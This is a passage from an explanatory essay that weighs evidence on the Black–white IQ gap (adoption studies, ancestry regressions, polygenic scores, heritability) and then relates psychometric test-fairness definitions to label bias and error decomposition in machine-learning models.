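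Rushton and Jensen objected that Dickens and Flynn had left out four tests with smaller gains or none. One, the Wonderlic, showed a gain of 2.4 points between 1970 and 2001. On another, the Kaufman battery for children, Black scores fell by a point between 1983 and 2004. Dickens and Flynn had given reasons for each omission, mostly doubts about the samples. Rushton and Jensen also averaged the earlier and later scores in Dickens and Flynn's data and found a gain of only 3.44 points. They estimated that the gap had narrowed by between zero and 3.44 points over the past century.

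The complaint about omitted tests is reasonable, since including them would lower the estimate. The complaint about arithmetic is weaker because successive editions of the tests came out 13 to 17 years apart, so a gain between two editions covers only about half of the thirty years. The Wechsler test for children, the only one with samples from both 1972 and 2002, shows a gain of 5.67 points.

Later evidence is mixed. Turkheimer and colleagues cite achievement test data compiled by the sociologist Sean Reardon, in which the reading gap shrank from well over one standard deviation for children born in 1943 to slightly more than half of one for those born in 2003. Connor replies that the narrowing stopped around 1990, and cites a national sample of nine- and ten-year-olds tested between 2018 and 2021. Their gap was 1.03 standard deviations, or about 15 points, far above what Dickens and Flynn's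 trend implies for children of that age. These children took a different test, so the result alone cannot show whether the gap has grown, but it is a reason to doubt that the gap has fallen to 9 or 10 points.

Dickens and Flynn found that the gap grows with age. In 1972 it was 10 points at age 4 and 21 points at age 23, and in 2002 it was 4.5 and 15.5 points at the same ages. Rushton and Jensen attribute the widening to genes, whose influence on IQ grows as people age. Disadvantages that accumulate through childhood would produce the same pattern.

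Dickens and Flynn estimated that the gap in *g* shrank by 5.1 points, almost as much as the gap in IQ. This suggests that environmental conditions can change the *g* gap too, which counts against Connor's claim that if the cause were environmental, the gap would be no larger on tests more closely tied to *g*.

Dickens and Flynn concluded that the environment had narrowed the gap, and changes in ancestry are far too small to have caused the narrowing. Neither side can infer the cause of the remaining gap from its size. Connor treats sixty years of policy as a fair test of the environmental explanation, but it would be fair only if those policies had made conditions equal.

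### Children adopted into white families

Adoption is as close as researchers can come to a common garden. In the Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study, Sandra Scarr and Richard Weinberg tested children whom advantaged white families had adopted, and tested them again ten years later. Weinberg, Scarr and Waldman (1992), in *The Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study*, report on the second round, which covered 101 families. *Race, Genes, Evolution, and IQ* gives these averages:

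| Adopted child's biological parents | Average IQ at first test | Average IQ ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Both white | 111.5 | 105.6 |
| One Black, one white | 109.0 | 98.5 |
| Both Black | 96.8 | 89.4 |

All the averages fell partly because the tests and their norms had changed. The adoptive parents' scores fell too.

Hereditarians give the Minnesota Transracial Adoption Study more weight than any other adoption study. If a 15-point gap were entirely genetic, children with one Black parent would average 7.5 points below white children raised in the same conditions, and children with two Black parents would average 15 points below. At follow-up, the differences were 7.1 and 16.2 points. Michael Levin and Richard Lynn argued that the results strongly supported a genetic cause. Waldman, Weinberg and Scarr replied to them in *Racial-Group Differences in IQ in the Minnesota Transracial Adoption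 Study* (1994).

The children had, however, grown up in different conditions. Those with two Black parents were considerably older when adopted, and at the first test they had spent less than half as long in their new homes as the other children had. Some of the original children also missed the second round of testing. Thomas (2016), in *Racial IQ Differences among Transracial Adoptees*, explains that if the white children who drop out are mainly low scorers and the Black children who drop out are not, the gap among those who remain grows even though nobody's ability has changed. In Minnesota, the white children who returned had scored higher at the first test than the white group as a whole, and the other groups showed no such pattern. Thomas concludes that most of the Black adoptees' disadvantage disappears after accounting for these losses and for other adoption studies.

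*Race, Genes, Evolution, and IQ* goes further and attributes the follow-up differences entirely to the children lost to follow-up. That cannot be right, because losses among white adoptees cannot explain the 9-point gap between children with one Black parent and children with two. Differences in adoption histories could explain that gap, but the data do not show how much of it they account for.

Two other studies do not show the Minnesota pattern. In the early 1970s, Barbara Tizard tested children in English residential nurseries. The groups did not differ on two of three tests, and on the third, Black and mixed-race children averaged 107.7 and white children 101.3. In 1986, Elsie Moore compared 46 Black and mixed-race children adopted by middle-class families. The half adopted by white families averaged 117.1, and the half adopted by Black families averaged 103.6. This 13.5-point difference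 is nearly as large as the Black–white gap in the general population. Having one white biological parent made no difference to the children's scores.

These studies are small. Tizard's analysis of four-and-a-half-year-olds included only nine children with two Black parents. Hereditarians also argue that the children were too young for genetic differences to show fully, and only the Minnesota researchers retested theirs as adolescents.

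Hereditarians also cite Korean children adopted in Europe, who appear to score above white children. Thomas shows how rising scores across the population can produce this result. Nineteen Korean adoptees in Belgium averaged 118.7 in 1983 on a test whose norms dated from 1954. The researchers corrected for the 29 years at the American rate of 3 points a decade and still found an advantage. But French and Belgian scores had probably risen about twice as fast. At 0.6 points a year, the correction is 29 × 0.6, or 17.4 points, and the average falls to 101.3.

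### Children of American soldiers in Germany

In 1961 the psychologist Klaus Eyferth compared the IQs of two groups of children raised in Germany by white German mothers after the Second World War. One group had Black American soldiers as fathers, and the other had white American soldiers. The children of Black fathers averaged 96.5 and the children of white fathers 97. If a 15-point Black–white gap were entirely genetic, the averages would have differed by about 7.5 points.

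Rushton and Jensen replied that Black soldiers were not representative of Black Americans, since the army rejected many men with low test scores. Flynn had calculated in 1980 that white soldiers were just as far above their own population's average, so selection would not have erased a genetic gap. The study has no scores for the fathers, so this calculation is the only evidence that the two groups were comparably selected. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Rushton and Jensen's claim that genes account for about 80 percent of the gap, which would predict a difference of about 6 points.

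A 1974 study by Lee Willerman and others compared children who each had one Black and one white parent, which held their mix of ancestry constant. Those with white mothers averaged 9 IQ points higher than those with Black mothers. Pregnancy or upbringing may explain the difference. The two groups of couples may also have differed in other ways, since the parents chose their own partners.

### Ancestry and test scores

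African Americans have about 20 percent European ancestry on average, but the share varies widely from person to person, and researchers can estimate it from DNA. Connor considers studies that use these estimates the best evidence for the hereditarian view. In a typical study, researchers use a regression to predict test scores from each person's ancestry and self-identified race. Connor reasons that if the gap came from how society treats Black people, racial identity should predict scores and ancestry should not. In the studies Connor cites, scores instead fall as African ancestry rises, and racial identity often adds little to the prediction.

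Schraiber and Edge work out what the slope of such a line measures. Let *θ* be the share of a person's ancestry that is European, and let *G* and *E* be the genetic and environmental differences between people of entirely European and entirely African ancestry. People with no European ancestry have some average genetic contribution *g*₀ and some average environmental contribution *e*₀. If genetic effects add up, the average genetic contribution at share *θ* is *g*₀ + *θG*. If conditions also improve steadily as European ancestry rises, the average environmental contribution is *e*₀ + *θE*. Adding the two gives:

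expected score = (*g*₀ + *θG*) + (*e*₀ + *θE*) = (*g*₀ + *e*₀) + *θ*(*G* + *E*)

The slope of the line is therefore *G* + *E*. A slope of 15 points fits a *G* of 15 and an *E* of 0 as well as it fits a *G* of 0 and an *E* of 15. It also fits a *G* of −7.5 and an *E* of 22.5, which would mean that African ancestry brings a genetic advantage. Testing more people makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't help separate *G* from *E*.

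Connor's comparison assumes that *E* is zero once racial identity is in the equation. But the identity variable captures only what people who identify as Black have in common. It leaves out differences in their conditions, such as better treatment of people with lighter skin, and those differences can correlate with ancestry.

Medical records suggest that living conditions do vary with ancestry. *Tread lightly interpreting group differences in genetic risk* (Kleman, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of African Americans in which 30 diseases were significantly correlated with genetic ancestry. People with more African ancestry were more likely to be diagnosed with 28 of them. Kleman and colleagues find such a one-sided pattern difficult to explain genetically, because there is little evidence that some populations carry more harmful variants than others. Poverty, racism and poor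 access to health care would easily explain it.

Connor points out that medical researchers use the same ancestry method for asthma, diabetes and other conditions. For a few traits, such as prostate cancer and end-stage kidney disease, it has led them to specific variants with large effects, which confirmed a genetic cause. Kleman and colleagues write that for most traits it has led to no variants with effects large enough to explain the correlation with ancestry.

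Comparing siblings would be a better test. Full siblings have the same expected ancestry, but by chance one may inherit slightly more European DNA than another. Since they share a home, comparing them removes many environmental differences. Schraiber and Edge warn that it doesn't remove all of them, because people may treat a lighter-skinned sibling differently. They don't estimate how large that effect would be.

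Another method looks at where in the genome a person's African and European segments lie. Suppose European ancestry changes a trait by +1, −1, +1 and −1 units at four locations. Which segments a person has then matters a great deal, but the effects cancel, so the two source populations have the same genetic average. If all four effects are +1 instead, the populations differ as much as effects of this size allow, yet the location of the segments makes no difference among people with equal shares of European ancestry. The method detects how much the effects vary across locations, while *G* depends on their average. It can therefore find a large genetic signal where *G* is zero and none where *G* is large.

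The algebra holds even if the reported slopes are accurate, but some of the studies also warrant caution for other reasons. In January 2026 The New York Times reported that a group of fringe researchers had gained access by deception to protected data from a National Institutes of Health study of adolescents and used it in at least 16 papers claiming biological evidence of racial differences in intelligence. Mainstream geneticists have rejected the work as biased and unscientific.

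### Polygenic scores

If researchers knew every genetic variant that affects IQ and the size of each effect, they could calculate *G* directly. Polygenic scores are an attempt at this. In a genome-wide association study, researchers compare the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common among those with more of a trait, and estimate each variant's effect. A person's polygenic score is the sum of the estimated effects of the variants that person carries.

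Connor reports that Black Americans have lower average polygenic scores for educational attainment than white Americans. In one analysis he cites, the scores accounted for a fifth of the relationship between African ancestry and lower test results. He concedes that such findings are "not yet definitive", because they depend on whether polygenic scores are comparable across ancestries.

Kleman and colleagues give several reasons to think they are not. The scores predict less well for people who are genetically further from those in the original study. Researchers have found only some of the relevant variants, and the undiscovered ones may favor a different group. Genotyping equipment reads DNA only at selected points, which stand in for the causal variants better in some populations than in others.

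Differences in conditions can also bias the estimated effects of genetic variants. Suppose a variant is more common in a region with good schools. Unless the researchers correct fully for region, they will credit the variant with some of the benefit of schooling. Thousands of small errors of this kind can add up to a large difference between populations that genes did not cause.

Unadjusted polygenic scores may show a group difference that does not exist, so some researchers adjust them statistically to keep ancestry from shifting the average. But the adjustment can hide real differences. Skin color is highly heritable and differs genetically between populations, yet when Kleman and colleagues applied a standard adjustment to polygenic scores for it, the group differences disappeared.

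Hereditarians can also argue, without relying on test scores, that because populations differ genetically and IQ is heritable, it would be surprising if their genetic averages for IQ were exactly equal. The writer Sam Harris made this argument in a podcast with Charles Murray. Kleman and colleagues answer it with simulations of a trait influenced by many genetic variants. The frequencies of these variants drifted apart in two populations, but this did not predict whether the populations' genetic averages for the trait differed, because variants that raise the trait offset variants that lower it. *The background and legacy of Lewontin's apportionment of human genetic diversity* adds that in simple models, traits that natural selection has not acted on should differ little between human populations. Selection can create larger differences, but how much it has acted on most human traits is unknown.

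Harris is probably right that no two populations have exactly the same genetic average, but his claim would be true even if the difference were a tenth of a point in either direction.

### New estimates of heritability

Newer genetic methods also bear on the first step of Jensen's argument, that IQ is highly heritable. A child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so genetic differences between siblings are largely independent of their parents' circumstances. Researchers can use those differences to estimate genetic effects separately from the effects of family upbringing. The Infinitesimal's *What are we learning from the genes of siblings?* describes a study by Tan and others that did this for 34 traits, with up to about 100,000 families for some of them. A weakness of the method is that researchers can estimate a variant's effect only from families in which a parent carries two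 different versions of it.

The average heritability of about 0.3 from within-family studies covers many traits, and Turkheimer stresses that there is still no good within-family figure for IQ. He expects even 0.3 to prove somewhat high. Whole-genome studies still give lower estimates than the older twin studies, since rare variants seem to add little. According to Turkheimer, parents' IQs account for about half the variation in their children's IQs, while a properly controlled polygenic score accounts for 5 percent at best.

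Heritability may also depend on social class. Turkheimer and colleagues cite an analysis of many studies that estimated the heritability of intelligence in the United States at about 26 percent among poor children and 61 percent among wealthy ones. Jensen's argument depends on high heritability among Black Americans too, who are more likely than white Americans to be poor. In 2020 Bryan Pesta and others reported that heritability did not differ between racial groups, which they took as support for the hereditarian view. *Race, Ethnicity, and the Scarr-Rowe Hypothesis*, a critique of their work, finds severe flaws at every step and argues that its most reliable result contradicts the hereditarian view.

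### Three conclusions that people confuse

Critics of the hereditarian view draw conclusions of different strengths, and a reader can easily mistake one for another.

The most modest claim is that environmental causes alone could explain the gap. Most participants accept this, including some who doubt that environmental causes alone do explain it. The American Psychological Association's task force implied it by saying that no one knew the cause, and Herrnstein and Murray allowed that genes might have no role. The British psychologist Nicholas Mackintosh judged the adoption studies inconclusive and fully compatible with an entirely environmental gap. Connor calls the environment-only theory "no longer empirically plausible", but he has not shown this, because each line of evidence he offers is compatible with a *G* of zero.

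Turkheimer, Harden and Nisbett defend a stronger conclusion, that there is currently no good evidence for a genetic contribution. They leave open the possibility that genes play some part. Their conclusion fits the genetic studies well, since ancestry slopes cannot separate *G* from *E* and polygenic scores are not comparable between populations. The Minnesota follow-up is the main evidence for a genetic contribution, but it is weak because the children had unequal adoption histories.

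Other work, including *Race, Genes, Evolution, and IQ*, concludes that the evidence favors an environmental explanation of the whole gap. A 2012 review by Nisbett and others concluded that known environmental factors can account for all of it. Thomas comes close, suggesting that adopted children of different races would have similar IQs if they grew up in the same environment. The German study, Moore's adoption study and the narrowing of the gap all support this view. Together with the rise in scores over time, they are strong evidence that environment matters a great deal. The case that it explains the whole gap is much weaker, because it rests on a few small studies and nobody has measured the total effect of the conditions in which Black and white Americans live.

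Surveys of experts cannot show how many hold each view. Nisbett, writing with Turkheimer and Harden, notes that only about 5 percent of the people invited to a more recent survey answered any one set of questions. More than half of the respondents to that survey and to Snyderman and Rothman's chose an answer that included zero genetic contribution. But one such answer was 0 to 40 percent, which someone who attributed a third of the gap to genes could also have chosen. Nisbett's larger complaint is that respondents could not answer that no meaningful estimate is possible, which he considers the only reasonable answer.

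Connor accepts that a large majority of published opinion supports the environmental view. He attributes this to dishonesty, arguing that many informed people privately doubt the view but defend it to avoid encouraging racism. His evidence is largely what colleagues have told him. Fear of professional consequences may well keep some people quiet, but that doesn't make the ancestry studies any better at separating genetic from environmental effects.

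Turkheimer argues that the question is not scientific. In *Origin of Race Differences in Intelligence is Not a Scientific Question*, he compares it with the question of why individuals differ in IQ. Behavior geneticists have an accepted theory for estimating heritability from data on twins and adopted children, so they can settle disagreements by collecting more data. There is no accepted method for estimating the genetic share of a difference between races. The two sides therefore trade intuitions about the same few studies, and Turkheimer thinks the argument has made no significant progress in thirty years.

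Turkheimer can accept that *G* has a clear meaning, as the difference that a common garden experiment would find, and still object, because nobody can run that experiment on people. He asks hereditarians to say in empirical terms what "partly genetic" means, and whether it implies, for example, that some of the gap would remain after any change in the environment. The slope in Connor's ancestry studies does not provide an empirical measure of *G*, because it equals *G* + *E*.

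Turkheimer also criticizes his fellow opponents of the hereditarian view. He argues that by disputing it study by study, they treat it as a legitimate research program. This leads onlookers to expect a compromise in which the gap is partly environmental and partly genetic, although nothing in the evidence points to that answer.

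## How can a test, or the answer key for an AI system, mislead about a group?

Dividing a 15-point gap in scores into a genetic difference *G* and an environmental difference *E* explains a gap in ability only if the same score reflects the same ability in both groups. If the test understates ability by 5 points in the lower-scoring group only, the gap in ability is 10 points, and the other 5 come from the test.

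Researchers who study tests began to measure this kind of error after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which barred employers and federally funded universities from discriminating by race. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) traces the work that followed and compares it with later research on machine learning.

### Cleary's regression line

Colleges use admission tests to predict how well applicants will do, so T. Anne Cleary compared the predictions with the grades students later earned. A regression line fitted to all students' scores and grades gives a predicted grade average for each score. In *Test Bias*, Cleary (1966) called a test biased for members of a group if the predictions for them were consistently too high or too low.

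Suppose the line predicts a grade average of 2.5 for students who score 1000. If Black students with that score average 2.8, and also do better than predicted at other scores, the test underrates them. If they average 2.5, as white students with that score do, and the groups also match at other scores, one line fits both groups and the test passes, even if Black students score lower on average.

Cleary applied this check to the SAT at three integrated colleges. She identified students' race from admissions records, a list of Black students from the civil rights organization NAACP, and class photographs. She found little evidence that the SAT was a biased predictor of grades. Larger studies later found that it overpredicts the grades of Black students, who on average earn lower grades than white students with the same scores.

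Konold and Canivez (2010) cite several studies in which ability tests predicted school achievement about equally well across groups. In one, Weiss and Prifitera (1995) used the Wechsler test for children to predict scores on an achievement test and found no differences in prediction between African American and white children.

Hereditarians have good reason to cite this evidence. If tests seriously underrated Black students, those students should do better than their scores predict, and in these studies they do not. Herrnstein and Murray relied on such comparisons in *The Bell Curve*. In 2000 the psychologists John Hunter and Frank Schmidt declared the issue of test bias "scientifically dead". Even if they were right, the cause of the gap in ability would still be an open question.

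### Thorndike's objection and Darlington's proof

In 1971 Robert Thorndike objected that Cleary's definition assumes the outcome, such as college grades, is itself an unbiased measure. He also objected that a test that passes Cleary's check can still exclude many capable members of the lower-scoring group.

Suppose scores and outcomes follow bell curves with the same spread in both groups, and a test correlates 0.5 with later success. One regression line fits both groups, but group B's average score is one standard deviation below group A's. Because the test predicts only moderately well, the line puts B's average outcome just half a standard deviation lower. The college admits everyone who scores above A's average, and counts as successful any student whose outcome would be above A's average.

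In group A, 50 percent would succeed and 50 percent get in. In group B, 31 percent would succeed but only 16 percent get in. Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be equal across groups, even if that meant using different cutoffs. Here the ratio is 1 for group A and about 0.5 for group B.

The same year, Richard Darlington showed that the two definitions conflict by writing each as a rule about correlations. Here *a* is the correlation between group membership and the outcome, and *v* is the correlation between test score and outcome. Each definition then determines how strongly group membership may correlate with test scores. The last column uses *a* = 0.2, the value in Darlington's graph, and *v* = 0.5.

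| Definition of a fair test | Required correlation between group and score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: people with equal scores have equal average outcomes | *a* ÷ *v* | 0.4 |
| Thorndike: people are selected in proportion to those who would succeed | *a* | 0.2 |
| People with equal outcomes have equal average scores | *a* × *v* | 0.1 |
| Both groups have the same average score | 0 | 0 |

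Cleary's and Thorndike's rules agree only if *a* ÷ *v* equals *a*, which requires either *a* = 0 (the groups do not differ in the outcome) or *v* = 1 (the test predicts perfectly). Hutchinson and Mitchell add that the translation into correlations is exact only when the quantities follow normal distributions.

Under these formulas, Cleary's rule also has an odd consequence: the worse a test predicts, the larger the group difference in scores that the rule treats as fair. If *v* falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the correlation it requires between group and score rises from 0.4 to 0.8.

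Researchers proposed further definitions of test fairness until about 1976, when the work largely stopped. Nancy Cole, who had proposed one, later wrote that the field had found no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair.

### Test fairness and machine learning

Hutchinson and Mitchell show that machine learning researchers arrived at many of the same definitions decades later. They compare a test question to an input of a model, and the scoring of a test to a simple model that adds up its inputs. Cole's 1973 definition, under which people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in every group, is the same as "equality of opportunity", which machine learning researchers introduced in 2016. Researchers in both fields also proved that several definitions cannot all hold at once when groups have different base rates, meaning that the outcome occurs more often in one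 group than in another.

The testing researchers had also disagreed about whether to judge a test or its use. Cleary treated bias as a property of the test, while Thorndike and Cole treated fairness as a property of how someone uses it. The same question arises for an AI model, because changing its decision threshold can change which group it harms without changing the model.

In 1979 Janice Scheuneman called a test question unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. Test makers still check each question this way to find ones to investigate or remove. The check is one of the testing field's main tools, but Hutchinson and Mitchell found no counterpart to it in machine learning.

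### Measurement invariance

Similarly, a whole test has measurement invariance if people with the same underlying ability get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to. The groups may still differ in ability.

Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, give an example from the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children. Its Learning Names subtest uses names from Dutch fairy tales, which children of Moroccan or Turkish descent may not know. A child who already knows the names will probably remember them more easily than a child with an equally good memory who does not.

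Nobody can observe ability directly, so researchers infer it from several subtests that depend on the same ability. For each subtest they write:

subtest score = intercept + loading × ability + remainder

The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and the intercept is the expected score when ability is zero on the chosen scale. If the groups differ only in ability, the gap on each subtest must be proportional to its loading. For example, if the ability gap is one unit and two subtests have loadings of 3 and 2, the gaps should be 3 points and 2 points. If the second gap is 5 points, ability cannot explain the extra 3 points. The intercepts must differ, so one group scores lower on that subtest than the other at every level of ability.

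Wicherts and Dolan compared 196 Dutch majority children with 131 children of Moroccan or Turkish descent, all about seven years old. Learning Names and another memory subtest had similar loadings, but the gap on Learning Names was far larger. On a vocabulary subtest the gap was 2.26 standard deviations, although it had the lowest loading of the three subtests measuring the same ability. Intercept differences on Learning Names, vocabulary and a storytelling subtest lowered the minority children's IQs by about 7 points. The Dutch education ministry used IQ cutoffs such as 70 and 85 to select children for special education, so an error of that size could put a child in the wrong school.

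The estimate of 7 points assumes that the other nine subtests are unbiased. The instructions for all twelve were in Dutch, so the true figure could be higher.

In 2004, an earlier team judged the same test highly valid for immigrant children. They found only slight differences between groups in how well it predicted school grades, and they found equal loadings across groups, but they did not compare the intercepts. This omission was common, as only 27 of 110 studies of measurement invariance published in 2005 tested whether intercepts differed.

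Studies of Black and white Americans have mostly found no such bias. Dolan and a colleague analyzed two children's intelligence tests and concluded that both were unbiased. Pandolfi (1997) found the same four factors in the Wechsler scores of white, Black and Hispanic children, although equal factors do not guarantee equal intercepts. Lubke, Dolan and colleagues (2003) also tested intercepts in *On the relationship between sources of within- and between-group differences*, using the scores of Black and white twins on a test of four mental abilities. A model with equal loadings and intercepts fit well and gave a gap of 1.16 standard deviations in the common factor.

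The twins came from schools in three states and did not represent the national population. The analysis included 105 Black and 85 white children, one from each pair of twins. In earlier simulations, Lubke and colleagues showed that the method could detect a moderate bias with 1,000 people in each group. With about 100 in each, a good fit is weaker evidence against bias.

The method also cannot detect a bias that lowers every subtest in proportion to its loading, because such a bias looks the same as a difference in ability. Unfamiliar words affect some subtests much more than others, so researchers can detect their effect. The Dutch result and the American ones can therefore all be correct.

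### Does invariance reveal the cause?

Lubke and colleagues argue that if a test is invariant, the differences between groups come from the same factors as the differences within them. They illustrate this with a version of Lewontin's seed example. Suppose soil quality mainly affects the plants' height, while genetic differences among the seeds mainly affect weight. The two plots will then differ most in height, while plants within each plot will vary most in weight, so a model that assumes one common factor will not fit the data.

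This makes some X-factors less likely, since a cause that acted on one whole group would have to produce the same pattern across subtests as ordinary differences in ability do. A hereditarian could also take it as support for Fuerst and Warne's assumption of common causation, that every cause of the gap also produces differences within groups.

But a factor in this sense is whatever the subtests have in common, and bad conditions that lower general ability could produce the same pattern as a genetic difference. In the twin data, Lubke and colleagues found that family social and economic status accounted for about 16 percent of the gap in the common factor, and for 20 percent among the second twins. This is compatible with invariance because status can affect the ability the test measures. Invariance suggests that a gap in scores reflects a gap in ability, but it doesn't show how much of that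 gap comes from *G* and how much from *E*.

### Why equal prediction can be a sign of bias

Cleary's check and measurement invariance usually conflict, as the psychologist Roger Millsap showed in 1997. Borsboom (2006), in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, complains that the field kept treating equal regression lines as evidence of an unbiased test.

The conflict arises because luck affects every test score. Suppose group A has an average ability of 100 and group B of 85, and an invariant test has a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80 percent of the variation in scores within each group reflects ability. Among people who score 100, those in group A have an average ability of 100. Those in group B have an average ability of 85 + 0.8 × (100 − 85), or 97, because their scores are far above their group's average and good luck helped some of them get there.

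If grades depend on ability in the same way in both groups, members of the lower-scoring group will earn slightly lower grades than members of the other group with the same score, so an unbiased test will overpredict their grades.

Suppose instead that one line fits both groups. People in B who score 100 must then have an average ability of 100, which means the test understates ability in group B. If it lowers everyone's score in B by 3 points, the group's average ability is 88 when its average score is 85. The average ability of those who score 100 is then 88 + 0.8 × 15, or 100. The 15-point gap in scores reflects a 12-point gap in ability.

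This result undermines the argument that equal prediction proves a test fair, but it does not eliminate the gap. In the example, the hidden bias is 3 points out of 15, and it would be 1.5 with a reliability of 0.9. An unbiased test would also overpredict Black students' grades, as the SAT has been found to do.

### When the outcome is biased too

This reasoning assumes the grades are correct. If instructors marked Black students' work too harshly, an unbiased test would overpredict those students' grades by more than luck explains, and so would appear to favor them. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise this possibility for the SAT, suggesting that it may be biased, but less so than the grades.

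If a test and the grades it predicts are both biased against a group, the two biases can cancel out when the test is checked against the grades. Suppose a test takes 5 points off the score of every member of a group, and harsh marking lowers their grades by as much as a 5-point drop in ability would. A student with an ability of 105 then has the score and grades of someone with an ability of 100. The group's members fall on the same regression line as everyone else, so the test passes Cleary's check.

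The studies that used achievement tests as the outcome may have this problem, because an IQ test and an achievement test may share a source of error, such as unfamiliar vocabulary. This possibility is a reason for caution, not evidence that the error exists. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, concluded more generally that checks that use only observed measures usually cannot show whether a test is biased.

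### An algorithm that used cost to stand for illness

An AI system's answer key can have the same fault. Developers train a model on past cases with recorded answers, called labels, and usually score it on other cases with labels from the same source. Label bias is error in these labels that differs by group.

The best-known case is the patient-scoring software that Barocas and colleagues cite, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied in a 2019 *Science* paper. The software's developers wanted to find the sickest patients, but trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Sicker patients generally cost more, but because Black patients had less access to care, the health system spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. At a given risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this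 disparity would raise the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

An invented example of a small hospital shows how such a model can pass every check. Groups A and B each have 60 patients, ten with one chronic condition, ten with two, and so on up to six. Each condition leads to $1,000 of spending for a patient in group A, but only $750 in group B, whose members find it harder to see a doctor. The model learns from past records and predicts every patient's cost exactly. The hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $4,000.

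In group A, patients with four or more conditions qualify. In group B, a patient with five conditions costs $3,750 and does not qualify, so only those with six get help.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted cost | $0 | $0 |
| High-cost patients the model misses | 0% | 0% |
| Patients with four or more conditions | 30 | 30 |
| Patients who get extra care | 30 | 10 |
| Patients with four or more conditions whom the model misses | 0% | 67% |

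An auditor with only the cost records sees just the first two rows, in which the model is perfectly accurate and treats the groups alike. The model also passes Cleary's check, since patients with the same score have the same recorded outcome. More records would not help, because they would contain the same difference in spending.

Groups A and B are equally sick, but the average predicted cost is $3,500 in group A and $2,625 in group B. Someone who read the predictions as measures of illness would conclude that group B is healthier, and might look for a reason in its members.

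### How much harm biased labels do

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured the effect of label bias by adding it to seven datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and census records. They changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, then tested the models on unaltered data.

With the original chest X-ray labels, the gap between men and women in sensitivity (the share of real cases a model finds) was 1 percentage point. When the researchers changed 20 percent of women's positive labels, the gap grew to 9 points, and when they changed 80 percent, it grew to 40 points. Removing all women from the training data produced a gap of only 6 points. Across the datasets, label bias generally did more damage than leaving a group out.

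The gap did not grow significantly when models predicted employment from census records or reoffending from criminal records, even after every positive label of the disadvantaged group was changed. The inputs in those datasets carry less information about race, so a model cannot easily apply the false labels to one group alone. With the employment records, the model's sensitivity fell for the other group too. The gap between groups can therefore be small even when the labels are badly biased.

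Ceccon and colleagues call their test data unbiased only in the sense that they did not alter it. Any bias in the original records remained, so the experiments show the effect of the added errors, not the total bias.

### Can an auditor find label bias?

In the same study, Ceccon and colleagues propose a way to detect label bias without a set of correct answers. They train a model on the suspect data and measure how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones for each group. False labels make the two kinds of case harder to tell apart, so the ranking should be worse for the group whose labels are wrong. As they changed more labels, their measure of bias rose in nearly all the datasets, though barely in the criminal records.

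The method works when errors make the labels inconsistent with the inputs. In the invented hospital, the errors leave the labels consistent with the inputs. The model ranks every high-cost patient above every other patient in both groups, so the measure would be zero. Ceccon and colleagues also acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data in which the groups really differ. The psychologists face the same problem, because a bias that acts like a difference in ability looks the same as one.

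Methods from 2026 have similar limits. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* describes a way to trace a model's mistakes to the training examples that contributed most to them, which may be mislabeled. The researchers tried it on handwritten digits and chest X-rays after deliberately changing some labels. But the search starts from predictions that don't match the test labels. If the test labels share the training labels' bias, a prediction that repeats the error counts as correct, and the search never examines it.

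*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) covers systems that mark which pixels of an image belong to an object. Its method compares human annotations with a model's predictions, and can show which group's annotations are wrong and whether they mark too much or too little. The method is less sensitive when the model learns the systematic error in the annotations, or when the groups already differed for other reasons. Its measures therefore indicate possible bias but do not estimate the true error. A small set of carefully checked labels gives more direct confirmation.

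Fairness corrections that rely on the suspect labels cannot replace such a check. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* cites a 2019 result by Avrim Blum and Kevin Stangl that enforcing common fairness criteria when labels are biased can make performance worse for most groups. In the invented hospital, requiring the model to miss the same share of high-cost patients in each group would change nothing, because it already misses none in either.

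Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing the risk scores with measures of illness, which the software had not been trained to predict. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to collect several possible labels and choose among them with help from people who know the field. A replacement label also needs checking. A count of diagnosed conditions tracks illness more closely than cost does, but a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses as well as lower bills.

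## Why can an accurate AI model still do worse for one group?

Even if every label is correct, a model can make more mistakes about one group because its developers had little data on that group, chose a model too simple to fit it, or had less informative inputs for its members. Error rates can also differ because the outcome is more common in one group or because the data leave out some of a group's members. A better model would fix only some of these problems.

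### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians divide a model's error into three parts. Suppose we train the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of past patients, and use each one to estimate the risk that a certain patient will die in hospital. Suppose also that the true probability, given everything in the patient's record, is 30 percent.

- Noise is the error that remains even if a copy answers exactly 30 percent, because the patient will either die or survive.
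- Bias is the error that arises because the copies are wrong on average. The word is a technical term here and does not imply prejudice.
- Variance is the error that arises because the copies disagree with one another.

If researchers measure error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome, the three parts add up to the expected error. The noise is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. If the copies answer 40 percent on average, bias adds (0.4 − 0.3)², or 0.01. If their answers have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, variance adds 0.2², or 0.04. The total is 0.26, most of it noise.

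A Bayes-optimal model, the best predictor possible from the given inputs, has no bias and no variance. Its only error is noise.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, applied this split to group gaps:

gap in error = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance

Differences between groups in bias, variance and noise can cancel out, so equal error rates can hide a model that fits one group badly. A more flexible model reduces bias, more training examples reduce variance, and only additional information about each person reduces noise. Chen and colleagues proved that if noise differs between groups, equal error rates require either new information or extra bias or variance. Adding bias or variance closes the gap by making the model worse than it could be.

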